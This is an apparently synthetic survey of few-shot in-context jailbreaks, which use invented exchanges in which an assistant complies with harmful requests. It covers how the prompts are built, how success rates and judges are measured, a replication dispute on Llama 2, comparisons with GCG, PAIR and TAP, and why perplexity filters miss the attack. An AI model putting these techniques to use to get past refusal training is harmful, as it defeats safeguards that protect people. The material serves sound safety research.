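# Few-shot in-context attacks on refusal-trained chat models

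## What a few-shot in-context attack is and how its success is measured

A few-shot in-context attack tries to get a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker writes a prompt containing a few invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. If the attack works, the model continues the pattern and answers the real request. The attack doesn't change the model's weights. It is a type of jailbreak, which is any prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

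### Refusal training and in-context learning

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations. This includes refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests through worked examples, preferences between answers or reinforcement learning. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a "refusal mechanism", meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

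Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that almost every chat model accepts text in three roles (system, user and assistant), usually separated by special markers, and that training treats the roles differently. User text can be rude, mistaken or harmful, because anybody might have typed it. Assistant text is usually the model's own output, which training is meant to improve, and it usually stays within the developer's limits. The attack consists of several assistant turns in a row that help with a crime, which makes them unlike most of the assistant text the model was trained on.

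In-context learning is a model's adaptation to a pattern in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers first demonstrated it in GPT-3. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French equivalents and ends with an English word alone, the model will translate that word into French even without an instruction to do so. More generally, the prompt contains $k$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ that all follow some rule, then a new input $x$, and the model supplies the $y$ that the rule would give. This is called few-shot prompting, and each pair is a "shot" or demonstration. People use it every day because it gives them finer control over the output than instructions alone. The attack is hard to remove because training a model to ignore patterns in its prompt would also remove much of its usefulness.

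### The attack and what it requires

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, built a jailbreak out of these parts and called it the In-Context Attack. The prompt is the sequence

$$[q_1, a_1, q_2, a_2, \dots, q_k, a_k, q]$$

where $q$ is the question that the attacker cares about, each $q_i$ is some other harmful request, and each $a_i$ is an answer that complies with it. Each pair $(q_i, a_i)$ is a harmful demonstration. With $k = 0$ the prompt is just the bare question, which a refusal-trained model should decline.

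The attack differs from ordinary few-shot prompting not only in its harmful content but also in how the examples relate to the final question. Every pair in the translation prompt is an instance of the task in the last line, whereas the attack's demonstrations can cover one kind of wrongdoing and the final question another. The pairs may share nothing with the question except that both involve a harmful request. Wei and colleagues interpret the attack as making the model more willing to comply in general. They also found that opening a prompt with one or two examples of an assistant refusing makes the model harder to jailbreak by other means, as one would expect if demonstrations shift the model's overall level of caution.

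Because the demonstrations don't have to match the question, an attacker doesn't need to already have the kind of information the attack is supposed to extract. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about weapons. In its tests, the attack worked on a topic the demonstrations did not cover when they spanned a wide range of other topics, but failed when they all came from a single other topic. It remains an open question whether "general willingness" is the right description of what the model picks up from the demonstrations. If willingness were perfectly general, a few helpful answers about cooking should make the attack somewhat more effective. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) mixes harmful demonstrations with benign ones, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request, to see whether both kinds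 push the model along one "comply" dimension or whether the harmful ones carry something more specific about how to treat harmful requests.

The attacker only needs to send text to the model and read its replies, with no access to its weights or gradients. Wei and colleagues point out that one set of demonstrations works for any number of questions and can be used against different models. Because the attack consists of ordinary language, a filter that looks for statistically improbable strings is unlikely to catch it. The attacker does need harmful answers to put in the demonstrations, and both research teams got theirs from another model with weaker safeguards or none.

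The interface is the more serious obstacle, because the plain form of the attack depends on the model treating the invented exchanges as earlier turns of a real conversation. Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that this requires access through an API, the programming interface that developers use, because consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not then let users insert a made-up history. A company that hosts a model can also strip the role markers from whatever a user submits, so an attacker can only use imitations of them. When Ackerman and Panickssery tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, stripping the markers was enough to stop prompts of up to 48 demonstrations on three of their four test sets. These restrictions don't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running it on their own machine controls the whole prompt.

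### Where "few" ends and "many" begins

Wei and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 demonstrations. They stopped at 20 largely because of the models' context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once. Developers measure this limit in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smaller open models in the study had windows of 4,096 tokens. Fifteen demonstrations filled these windows, except on Llama 2, where ten did because its system message was very long. Only GPT-4 could accept all 20.

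Context windows then grew, by Anil and colleagues' account, from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million within roughly a year. Their own prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens and hundreds of demonstrations. They called the result many-shot jailbreaking because "few-shot" suggests a short prompt, but the prompt is constructed in the same way. A workable convention puts the few-shot attack at roughly 1 to 20 demonstrations and many-shot jailbreaking at dozens to hundreds, though nobody has identified a number at which the attack becomes different in kind.

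Anil and colleagues nevertheless think the distinction matters for defence. Their analysis suggests that the ordinary training pipeline of the time was sufficient against the short version and failed only when contexts became long. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Wei and colleagues report success on 81% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4 with twenty demonstrations. Anil and colleagues used sixteen to ask Claude 2.0 for help with malicious tasks, and saw harmful replies to fewer than 6% of requests in every category. The two teams used different models and requests, so the figures can both be true. They also used different judges, so the percentages may not count the same thing.

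### Attack success rate and negative log-likelihood

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests to which the attacked model gives an answer that a judge counts as compliant. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a given harmful behaviour $y$, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ attack prompts aimed at that behaviour, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The model picks its most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always yields the same reply and the result is repeatable. Papers report the average over many behaviours as their main figure.

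The behaviours come from public benchmarks, and two recur throughout this literature. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), includes 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a standard procedure and classifier for scoring replies. The two aren't interchangeable, since in Wei and colleagues' tests Vicuna, an open chat model with fairly weak safeguards, complied with 1% of AdvBench requests and 19% of HarmBench requests without any attack. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless the no-attack rate is reported with it.

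Attack success rate is a poor measure of changes in the chance of a harmful answer when that chance is low, as it is for refusal-trained models shown only a few demonstrations. Suppose one demonstration raises the chance from one in a million to one in a thousand. A test of a hundred requests will most likely yield zero successes both before and after this thousandfold increase.

Negative log-likelihood gets round this by skipping the sampling. The researcher fixes a particular harmful answer in advance and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the score, and a lower score means that the answer has become more likely. In the example, the natural logarithm takes the score from 13.8 to 6.9, a drop that nobody could miss. In full, Anil and colleagues define

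$$\mathrm{NLL} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\big]$$

where $q^*$ is the final question, $a^*$ is the chosen harmful answer, and the average runs over many draws of both the demonstrations and the final pair. This is the measure on which they found that the attack strengthens along a smooth curve, a power law, as demonstrations accumulate.

One weakness of the measure is that it covers only one wording of an answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any specific paragraph is very improbable, even if the model is quite likely to produce a paraphrase of it. In Anil and colleagues' tests of insulting replies, Claude 2.0 insulted the user about half the time with around 8 demonstrations, yet the negative log-likelihood of the reference insults was still on the order of 100, which corresponds to a probability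 with more than forty zeros after the decimal point. Ackerman and Panickssery call the quantity a proxy, which seems right, since it shows the direction and speed of a change well but is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. They average over the tokens of an answer while Anil and colleagues add them up, so the values from the two papers can't be compared directly. The measure also depends on the developer exposing the model's probabilities, which is why Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models.

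### The judge

The attack success rate depends heavily on the judge $c$. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and it counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with this kind of matching, changing only the maximum reply length can change the success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not agreed on a length. Phrase matching also counts irrelevant chatter as a jailbreak, since it contains no refusal.

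A trained classifier is the usual replacement. HarmBench's is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to detect whether a reply exhibits the requested behaviour. HarmBench also tests a range of classifiers on replies that refuse at first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that answers some other request. Many of the classifiers then in use made errors on these. The last case matters here because an in-context attack fills the prompt with harmful answers to other requests, which the model can copy.

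On AdvBench, Wei and colleagues used both a phrase list and the HarmBench classifier, and a person read the reply and decided whenever the two disagreed. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it sort replies into refusals and potentially harmful ones. It was about 98% accurate on 2,000 cases that they had labelled by hand. That accuracy is good, but the 2% error rate is larger than most of the success rates they report for eight demonstrations or fewer, so small differences between those rates carry little information.

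*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of how much the choice of judge can matter for this attack. It scored the In-Context Attack on the same three models with a keyword list, a fine-tuned classifier and a general language model using StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring criteria.

| Model attacked | Keyword list | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT criteria |
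|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

On Vicuna, the attack looks like a serious problem or close to a failure depending on which judge scores the replies. All three judges agree in the cases where the attack barely worked. The classifier was the strictest judge on Vicuna, but for jailbreaks written in low-resource languages it reported far more successes than the StrongREJECT judge did. The comparison has no independent labels for individual replies, so it can't show which judge is wrong.

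Other teams have collected human labels, which help but don't settle the matter. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated judges with people who could label an attempt failed, partially successful or successful. Its yes-or-no comparison counts partial successes as successes, and counting them as failures could give a lower success rate for the same replies. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a panel of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 attempts, but missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. The labellers were experts in attacking models but had no special knowledge of biology, so even the reference labels are no guarantee that the science in a reply is correct.

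Most of these numbers are also not meant to measure whether the attacker got anything useful. AdvBench counts a reply as a success if it makes a "reasonable attempt" at the behaviour. HarmBench counts one if the model clearly tried, so a request for malicious software succeeds even when the code in the reply is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's competence from its safeguards, because otherwise a weak model would look safe merely for writing bad code. The rule is appropriate for testing whether a few demonstrations can overcome refusal training. However, an 80% success rate measures how often the attack overcame refusal, not how many of the answers would have been useful to a criminal.

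## Benchmark tests of how many examples are needed

Wei and colleagues released their paper in October 2023 and revised it twice in May 2024. The final version gives the attack's success rate with different numbers of demonstrations on four models, including Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4. All four models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### The first results

The team prepared twenty harmful demonstrations from AdvBench requests and placed them in the prompt as separate conversation turns. They kept each model's official system message, the developer's standing instructions at the top of the conversation. They tested the models on AdvBench and HarmBench and averaged the results over three repetitions.

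On AdvBench, Vicuna complied with 1% of requests with no demonstrations, 8% with one, 45% with five and 87% with ten. Llama 2 complied with 0% with one demonstration, 12% with five and 58% with ten. GPT-4 complied with 1% with five, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. One demonstration had little effect, and testing GPT-4 with no more than five would have led to the conclusion that the attack didn't work on it.

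Most of the rise came between five and ten demonstrations. The last column of this table shows the factor by which the odds of compliance grew, where the odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal.

| Model | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 45% | 87% | about 8 times |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 58% | about 10 times |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 46% | about 84 times |

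The GPT-4 factor is imprecise because a starting rate that rounds to 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the true factor between about 55 and 170. Even the low end is far higher than the factors for the other two models. The next ten demonstrations multiplied GPT-4's odds by only about 5.

Measured in odds, the first demonstration had about as much effect on Vicuna as the next four combined. It multiplied the odds of compliance by about 9 (anywhere from 6 to 17, given rounding), the next four together multiplied them by about 9 again, and the five after that by about 8. The first demonstration barely changed the compliance rate in percentage points, so an attacker would get few additional harmful answers from it, but it may still have had a considerable effect inside the model.

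The team tested nothing between five and ten demonstrations, so it isn't clear whether the attack's success rate on GPT-4 jumped at some point in that range or rose steadily. Llama 2's context window could fit at most ten demonstrations, so its tests stopped there, with the success rate at 58% and still rising.

### A failure to reproduce the result on Llama 2

A second team, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), tested the plain attack on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*. They used 50 AdvBench requests that an earlier group had picked to be distinct from one another. Mistral 7B, an open model with weaker safeguards, wrote the harmful answers for the demonstrations. With eight plain demonstrations, the success rate was 0%, whether measured by a list of refusal phrases or by Llama Guard,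 a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the true rate were 58%, the probability of seeing no successes in 50 independent requests would be less than one in a billion billion. Because eight demonstrations is fewer than ten, the fairer comparison may be with the 12% that Wei and colleagues found with five. Even at 12%, 50 failures in a row would happen only about once in 600 tries.

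Zheng and colleagues later re-implemented the attack for a more direct comparison. They shortened the demonstrations to about 64 tokens each so that more would fit, and removed any that closely resembled the request being tested.

| Demonstrations | Success by phrase list | Success by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0% | 0% |
| 64 | 84% | 92% |

Despite their different headline figures, both teams found that Llama 2 resists a small number of demonstrations before the attack's success rate rises steeply. Wei and colleagues saw most of the rise between five and ten demonstrations, whereas Zheng and colleagues saw all of it between 32 and 64, about six times as many. By the usual convention, the first result makes Llama 2 vulnerable to the few-shot attack, while the second makes it vulnerable only to many-shot jailbreaking. However, Zheng and colleagues reached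 success rates above 90% on the same model with eight demonstrations when they used strengthened variants of the attack.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the 2026 comparison of judges, also recorded a 0% success rate for this attack on Llama 2. That is evidence against the 58% figure only if the test used more than one or two demonstrations, since Wei and colleagues also got 0% with one.

### Which figures the second team had in mind

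Zheng and colleagues do not present their zero as conflicting with Wei and colleagues' results. Their main text says that near-zero rates on Llama 2 are consistent with those results. But their appendix quotes Wei and colleagues' 58% for ten demonstrations on Llama 2, and 46% on GPT-4, as results that their own stronger attack beats. These statements contradict each other, and both remain in the October 2024 revision.

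The discrepancy may have arisen because the second team drafted its main text from an older version of the paper by Wei and colleagues and didn't correct it after adding the newer numbers. That paper exists in three versions, dated 10 October 2023, 4 May 2024 and 25 May 2024. The first two list three authors and the third lists five. The second team's bibliography entry has three names, so they probably took it from one of the earlier versions, and the sentence about agreement may be based on the same version. The 58% in the appendix matches the final version.

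This is an inference from a list of names. It also requires one of the earlier versions to have reported a near-zero rate on Llama 2, which the author list can't establish. Even if correct, it would only explain why Zheng and colleagues thought the two papers agreed, and the final version's 58% would still conflict with their 0%.

### Possible causes of the disagreement

*EasyJailbreak* (2024), which introduced a software framework for running many jailbreaks under one setup, attributes the difficulty of comparing jailbreak results to researchers often using different data and target models. Here the model and the benchmark were the same, so there are fewer possible explanations for the difference in results.

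The system message can't be the cause unless one team's description is wrong, because both say they used Llama 2's official one. It would normally be the first thing to check, since it tells the model to be safe and leaving it out makes many attacks look much stronger. In a comparison that Zheng and colleagues compiled, one published jailbreak succeeded on 60.8% of requests without the message and on 2.0% with it.

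The two teams scored replies differently, but this is also unlikely to explain the gap between their results. Unlike most phrase lists, the one Zheng and colleagues used can undercount successful attacks, because it includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical". A reply that complies but calls the act illegal would count as a refusal. That may be why Llama Guard found more successes than the phrase list at 64 demonstrations. At eight demonstrations, however, Llama Guard also found none, and it would have had to miss a great many harmful replies to turn a rate near 58% into zero.

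Reply length also affects the measured success rate. Zheng and colleagues normally cut replies off at 100 tokens. When they allowed 512, the success rate of one strengthened variant fell from 38% to 18% as measured by the phrase list, and from 38% to 14% as measured by Llama Guard. Differences of that size could partly explain why two positive rates disagree. But the shorter limit gave the higher rate here, so it is a poor explanation for a rate of zero.

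Leakage occurs when the demonstrations are too similar to the test requests. Wei and colleagues took both from AdvBench. If a demonstration answers a request nearly the same as the test request, the model can adapt the demonstrated answer. The result then looks like a general loss of caution, although it is closer to copying.

Zheng and colleagues checked for this in their own attack. They used a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and dropped any demonstration whose similarity to the test request was 0.5 or higher (identical requests score 1). For one strengthened variant, this lowered the success rate from 38% to 30% with short replies but raised it from 18% to 24% with long ones. With 50 requests, these are changes of only four and three requests. Most replies also had a similarity below 0.5 to the nearest demonstration,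 so outright copying was rare.

Leakage is a weak explanation for the Llama 2 conflict for two further reasons. First, the original test, which found a 0% success rate, did not use the similarity filter. It excluded only demonstrations of the exact behaviour under test, so the attack failed even though near matches could still get in. Second, for leakage to produce most of a 58% success rate, around half of the test requests would each need a close match among just ten demonstrations.

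Demonstrations may also work better when they share the style and phrasing of the test requests, even if the topics differ. If so, this would inflate both teams' AdvBench figures, and a filter based on meaning could miss it. With demonstrations from AdvBench, the strengthened variant succeeded on 18% of AdvBench requests but only 2.5% of HarmBench requests. Another possible explanation is that Llama 2 is more likely to refuse HarmBench requests in general, although Vicuna, without any attack, complied with far more of them than of AdvBench requests.

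The placement of the examples is the most plausible cause. Wei and colleagues presented each demonstration as separate user and assistant turns, which resembles a record of the model's own past behaviour. The plain demonstration that Zheng and colleagues print as an example puts the request and answer together as ordinary text in a single user message, which resembles a document that a user has pasted in. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the role markers stopped most short versions of the attack, which suggests that this difference in format can have a large effect.

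The difference in format is documented, but its effect on Llama 2 is conjecture because neither team ran the same plain demonstrations in both formats. Zheng and colleagues also don't state how they laid out the examples in the later re-implementation, so it is harder to tell whether the zeros at 16 and 32 have the same cause.

**The length of the examples** could matter too. Ten of the first team's demonstrations filled Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens, so each was at most about 410 tokens long, and probably shorter because the system message took up part of the window. The second team's shortened demonstrations were about 64 tokens each, so 64 of them would also fill the window. In both studies, Llama 2 complied when harmful examples took up about as much of the prompt as would fit. It resisted 32 short demonstrations, which fill half the window, and Wei and colleagues saw a success rate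 of only 12% with five long ones, half the number that fit.

If the total amount of harmful text matters more than the number of examples, the two curves would lie much closer together. This is speculation, since neither team varied length and number separately. A nearly full context window may also weaken the model for another reason, such as the distance of thousands of tokens between the system message and the final question.

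The choice of examples is a less likely explanation for the difference. Zheng and colleagues note that they had to use their own demonstrations because the earlier team had not released its set, which might have been better. But selecting demonstrations more carefully did not by itself raise their result on Llama 2 above zero.

A small experiment could settle most of this, because Llama 2's weights are public. It would use one set of demonstrations, shown once as separate turns and once as running text, with the same requests and judge. Until someone runs it, the 58% is best treated as a result for one setup, and "ten examples are enough to jailbreak Llama 2" as a claim that did not hold when the setup changed.

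### Results on other models

The second team's plain attack worked on some models. With eight demonstrations, OpenChat 3.5 complied with 12% of requests as judged by the phrase list and 4% as judged by Llama Guard. For Starling 7B, the figures were 50% and 16%. The team also reports sizeable success rates on Qwen1.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. Llama 3 8B resisted the attack, as Llama 2 had.

According to Zheng and colleagues, Starling is a version of OpenChat trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Despite this training, it complied about four times as often as OpenChat on both measures. The extra training may have made the model better at following whatever pattern it sees, or it may have rewarded helpfulness more strongly than caution. The benchmark records only whether the model complied, so its results can't show which explanation is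 right.

These tests also don't give a number of examples that carries over from one model to another. In one study, the same method with five demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time on Vicuna and 1% on GPT-4. Even for a single model, the number needed depends on the rest of the prompt. With a different prompt design, Zheng and colleagues got a later version of GPT-4 to comply with 40% to 48% of requests after one demonstration, while Wei and colleagues needed ten to reach about the same rate.

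An attack success rate of zero proves much less than a positive result, which at least shows that the model will comply under the conditions of the test. In the second team's experiments, eight plain demonstrations succeeded against Llama 2 0% of the time, but a strengthened attack with eight demonstrations succeeded over 90% of the time. A developer who had run only the plain version would have badly overestimated the model's safety.

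## Comparisons with optimization-based jailbreaks

An attacker who relies on harmful demonstrations can write them once and use them for every request. An optimization-based jailbreak searches for a prompt by trying many candidates and keeping those that bring the model closer to complying. This search takes time and often requires access to the model's weights. If a few fixed demonstrations work as well, jailbreaking takes less effort and is open to more people than one would conclude from the earlier attacks.

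### How optimized attacks find their prompts

The best-known optimization-based jailbreaks date from 2023. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) and AutoDAN use numbers from inside the model to guide their search, while PAIR and TAP use only the model's replies.

GCG comes from the paper that introduced AdvBench. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make the model more likely to open its reply with agreement. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, it minimizes

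$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCG}} = -\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt including the suffix, $t$ is a short compliant opening, and $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that opening. This is negative log-likelihood again, applied to the first words of a reply instead of a whole answer. The attack depends on the model continuing to comply once it has started. GCG also uses gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the score, so the attacker needs the model's weights.

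AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the better candidates. It scores candidates using the model's output probabilities, which may be unavailable for a closed model. HarmBench has no GPT-4 results for AutoDAN or directly optimized GCG.

In PAIR and TAP, a second language model rewrites the request based on the target's reply. PAIR refines the wording over successive rounds, while TAP branches into several alternatives at a time. Both work against a closed model, but the attacker has to run or pay for the second model and send the target many queries.

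### The HarmBench comparison

Wei and colleagues ran their attack through HarmBench's public code and compared the results with those HarmBench had already published. HarmBench's figures date from February 2024, and those for the demonstration attack date from May 2024. The table's average without Llama 2 is calculated from the individual results.

| Attack | Five open models | Llama 2 only | Average without Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
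|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations | 59.8% | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| GCG | 58.8% | 33% | 65% | no result |
| AutoDAN | 49.2% | 1% | 63% | no result |
| GCG, transferred | 47.6% | 20% | 55% | 22% |
| TAP | 46.1% | 9% | 55% | 43% |
| PAIR | 42.6% | 9% | 51% | 39% |

The five open models are two sizes of Vicuna, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B. "Transferred" means the attacker optimized the suffix on other models and then reused it. The AutoDAN average is given as printed, but its five results average about 50%.

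Demonstrations had a higher average success rate than GCG by one percentage point, but only because of Llama 2. GCG did better on the other four models. The Llama 2 result also deserves the least confidence, since Zheng and colleagues found a 0% success rate on that model with up to 32 plain demonstrations on AdvBench. If the Llama 2 figure on HarmBench were also zero, the average for demonstrations would fall to about 50%, level with AutoDAN and well behind GCG.

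The lead on GPT-4 is much larger, but the attacks used for comparison were weak. Transferred GCG succeeded on 22% of requests, barely above the benchmark's rate of about 21% for GPT-4 with no attack. PAIR and TAP did better, but to save money, Mazeika and colleagues had replaced the closed models that some attacks originally used as helpers with Mixtral, an open model. They acknowledge that this can make an attack less effective. They also tested a version of TAP that used GPT-4 as both judge and target during the search, and it succeeded on 54.8% of requests. Wei and colleagues leave this version out of their table. Including it would cut their lead on GPT-4 from 22 points to about 10.

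The researchers gave their own attack as many demonstrations as each model could take. This was reasonable, since an attacker would do the same, but it meant comparing the strongest version of their method with a single standard setting of the others. The comparison favoured the optimized attacks in another respect, because they could try many candidates on a request before submitting a final prompt, whereas the demonstration attack didn't adapt to the request.

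Another problem with copying the baselines is that Wei and colleagues' tests don't seem to be identical to HarmBench's. They report that GPT-4 complied with 11% of HarmBench requests without an attack, about half the benchmark's own rate for the same version of the model. Their rate for the smaller Vicuna model was 19%, compared with 24% in the benchmark.

One possible explanation is that Wei and colleagues used only part of HarmBench, while the baselines they copied cover all 400 of its text requests. Those include 200 "standard" requests, 100 that come with extra context and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. On the standard requests alone, HarmBench's no-attack rates were 10% for GPT-4 and 21.5% for Vicuna, which are closer to the rates Wei and colleagues found.

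Copyright requests lower every attack's average on HarmBench, which counts them as successes only if the model reproduces the protected text. Against the smaller Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 90% of standard requests but only 2% of copyright requests, and its overall rate was about 66%. If the 62% for demonstrations came from standard requests alone, it should be compared with GCG's 90%. The paper doesn't mention using a subset, and its no-attack rate for Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation, so it remains a guess. Rerunning all the attacks on the same requests would settle the question.

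Anil and colleagues provide some evidence that demonstrations are a strong attack, though with far longer prompts. In 2024 a separate part of their team used its own code to test many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench with Claude 2.0, and reported a higher success rate than for any other technique in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin. But in the benchmark's February 2024 results for Claude 2, PAIR succeeded on only 4.8% of requests, transferred GCG on 2.7% and TAP on 2.0%, and asking directly worked about as often as TAP. Mazeika and colleagues also note that they couldn't switch off the filters in Claude's API, so these rates reflect the whole service and not just the model's refusal training.

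The HarmBench comparison shows that demonstrations can compete with optimized attacks, but it isn't strong enough to rank them.

### Cost and reuse

GCG is by far the slowest of these attacks. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, attacking all 400 text requests would take more than five days. A demonstration attack needs no search for each new request, so the model only has to process the prompt once and answer.

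This comparison leaves out the time needed to produce the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues obtained their harmful answers by running GCG against Vicuna. At 20 minutes each, twenty answers would take nearly seven hours. But they only had to do this once, and an attacker with access to an unguarded model could skip it.

GCG can also spread its computation over many requests by optimizing one suffix for all of them, but this lowers the success rate. On the five open models, a shared suffix succeeded on 52.0% of requests, compared with 58.8% for suffixes optimized separately for each request. The transferred version averaged 47.6%, but this overstates how well the suffixes transfer, because they were optimized on models that included both Vicunas and Llama 2. On Qwen and Mistral, the only two not used in the optimization, it succeeded on 38% and 65% of requests, respectively.

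PAIR and TAP normally start from scratch for each request. Their finished prompts can be reused on other models, but success rates vary widely. The prompts from the GPT-4 version of TAP worked on about 60% of requests with the smaller Vicuna, but only 8% with Llama 2 and under 1% with Claude 2.

Demonstrations take up much more space than an optimized suffix. In the experiments of Anil and colleagues, a GCG suffix was 20 tokens long, whereas the demonstrations in Wei and colleagues' tests could fill a window of 4,096 tokens. API providers usually charge by the token, so each request with demonstrations costs more to send. The extra charge is still small compared with the cost of 20 minutes of search, but the prompt's length rules the attack out wherever an application accepts only short messages.

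### Why some attacks are easier to filter

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds too improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it.

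GCG selects tokens for their effect on the reply, and its objective doesn't reward readable text, so it tends to produce strings that look like gibberish and have very high perplexity. Harmful demonstrations are fluent text, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to reject them.

Like few-shot demonstrations, some optimization-based attacks use readable text. PAIR and TAP have a language model write their requests, and AutoDAN starts from readable prompts. A perplexity filter defends against token-by-token search but offers much less protection against these other attacks. It can also reject harmless prompts that contain unusual text, as Wei and colleagues point out. They didn't test their own attack against such a filter.

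The attack can still be detected even though its prompts are fluent. A prompt containing ten openly harmful answers gives a classifier that looks at meaning much more to detect than a GCG prompt, which contains only the request and a meaningless string. Anil and colleagues suggest that a developer could also monitor for the repeated dialogue turns, although they found that the attack still worked in other formats.

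### Combining a suffix with demonstrations

If GCG suffixes and harmful demonstrations exploited different weaknesses, using both should work better than using either alone. Anil and colleagues tested the combination on AdvBench requests in 2024. The suffix made harmful answers far more likely when there were no demonstrations, but it made much less difference as the number of demonstrations grew.

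One reading is that both attacks work by overcoming the model's tendency to refuse, so a suffix adds little once the demonstrations have overcome it. Anil and colleagues favour a more mundane explanation, that a GCG suffix works only in the position for which the search optimized it. Adding demonstrations before the suffix shifts it by thousands of tokens and changes all the text that precedes it, so it might fail even if it exploited a completely separate weakness.

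Another result in the same paper fits the second explanation. Adding a different jailbreak, written in ordinary language, made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length tested. Other attacks can therefore still add to the effect of demonstrations, although that test used different requests.

The other result comes from Wei and colleagues, who put two examples of an assistant refusing at the start of the prompt as a defence. Against ready-made suffixes optimized on other models, this cut the success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2. When they ran GCG's search with the refusals already in place, the rate fell only from 95% to 75% on Vicuna and from 38% to 20% on Llama 2. This pattern would be expected if a suffix stops working when the surrounding text changes but a new search can find a replacement. On Qwen, however, the defence reduced the success of the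 freshly optimized attack more than that of the ready-made suffixes. The refusals may also have made the models more cautious, so these tests can't isolate the effect of position.

Gradient-guided attacks and readable ones seem to exploit at least partly different weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B to resist GCG, a gradient-guided attack, and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without that training. GCG's success rate was 69.5% on Zephyr and 5.5% on the new model. For TAP, which produces readable prompts, the rates were 66.5% and 60.8%. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test harmful demonstrations, so it isn't certain how these would compare, but because the demonstrations are fluent text, they seem more likely to behave like TAP.

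The natural next experiment is to optimize a suffix with the demonstrations already in the prompt. If that suffix still added little, the case for a shared weakness would be much stronger. Anil and colleagues think such a suffix might combine well with demonstrations, but they didn't make one. Optimization can also be used to select the demonstrations, as in *PANDAS*, a method for strengthening many-shot jailbreaking.

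### More examples or more attempts

An attacker can also send the same request again. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal nine times may produce a harmful answer on the tenth. If a single attempt at request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_i@k = 1-(1-p_i)^k$$

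An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. The probability of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

Yet in 2024, researchers who made repeated attempts on a set of harmful requests found that the average improved much more slowly. It followed a power law,

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathrm{ASR}_i@k\right)\approx a k^{-b}$$

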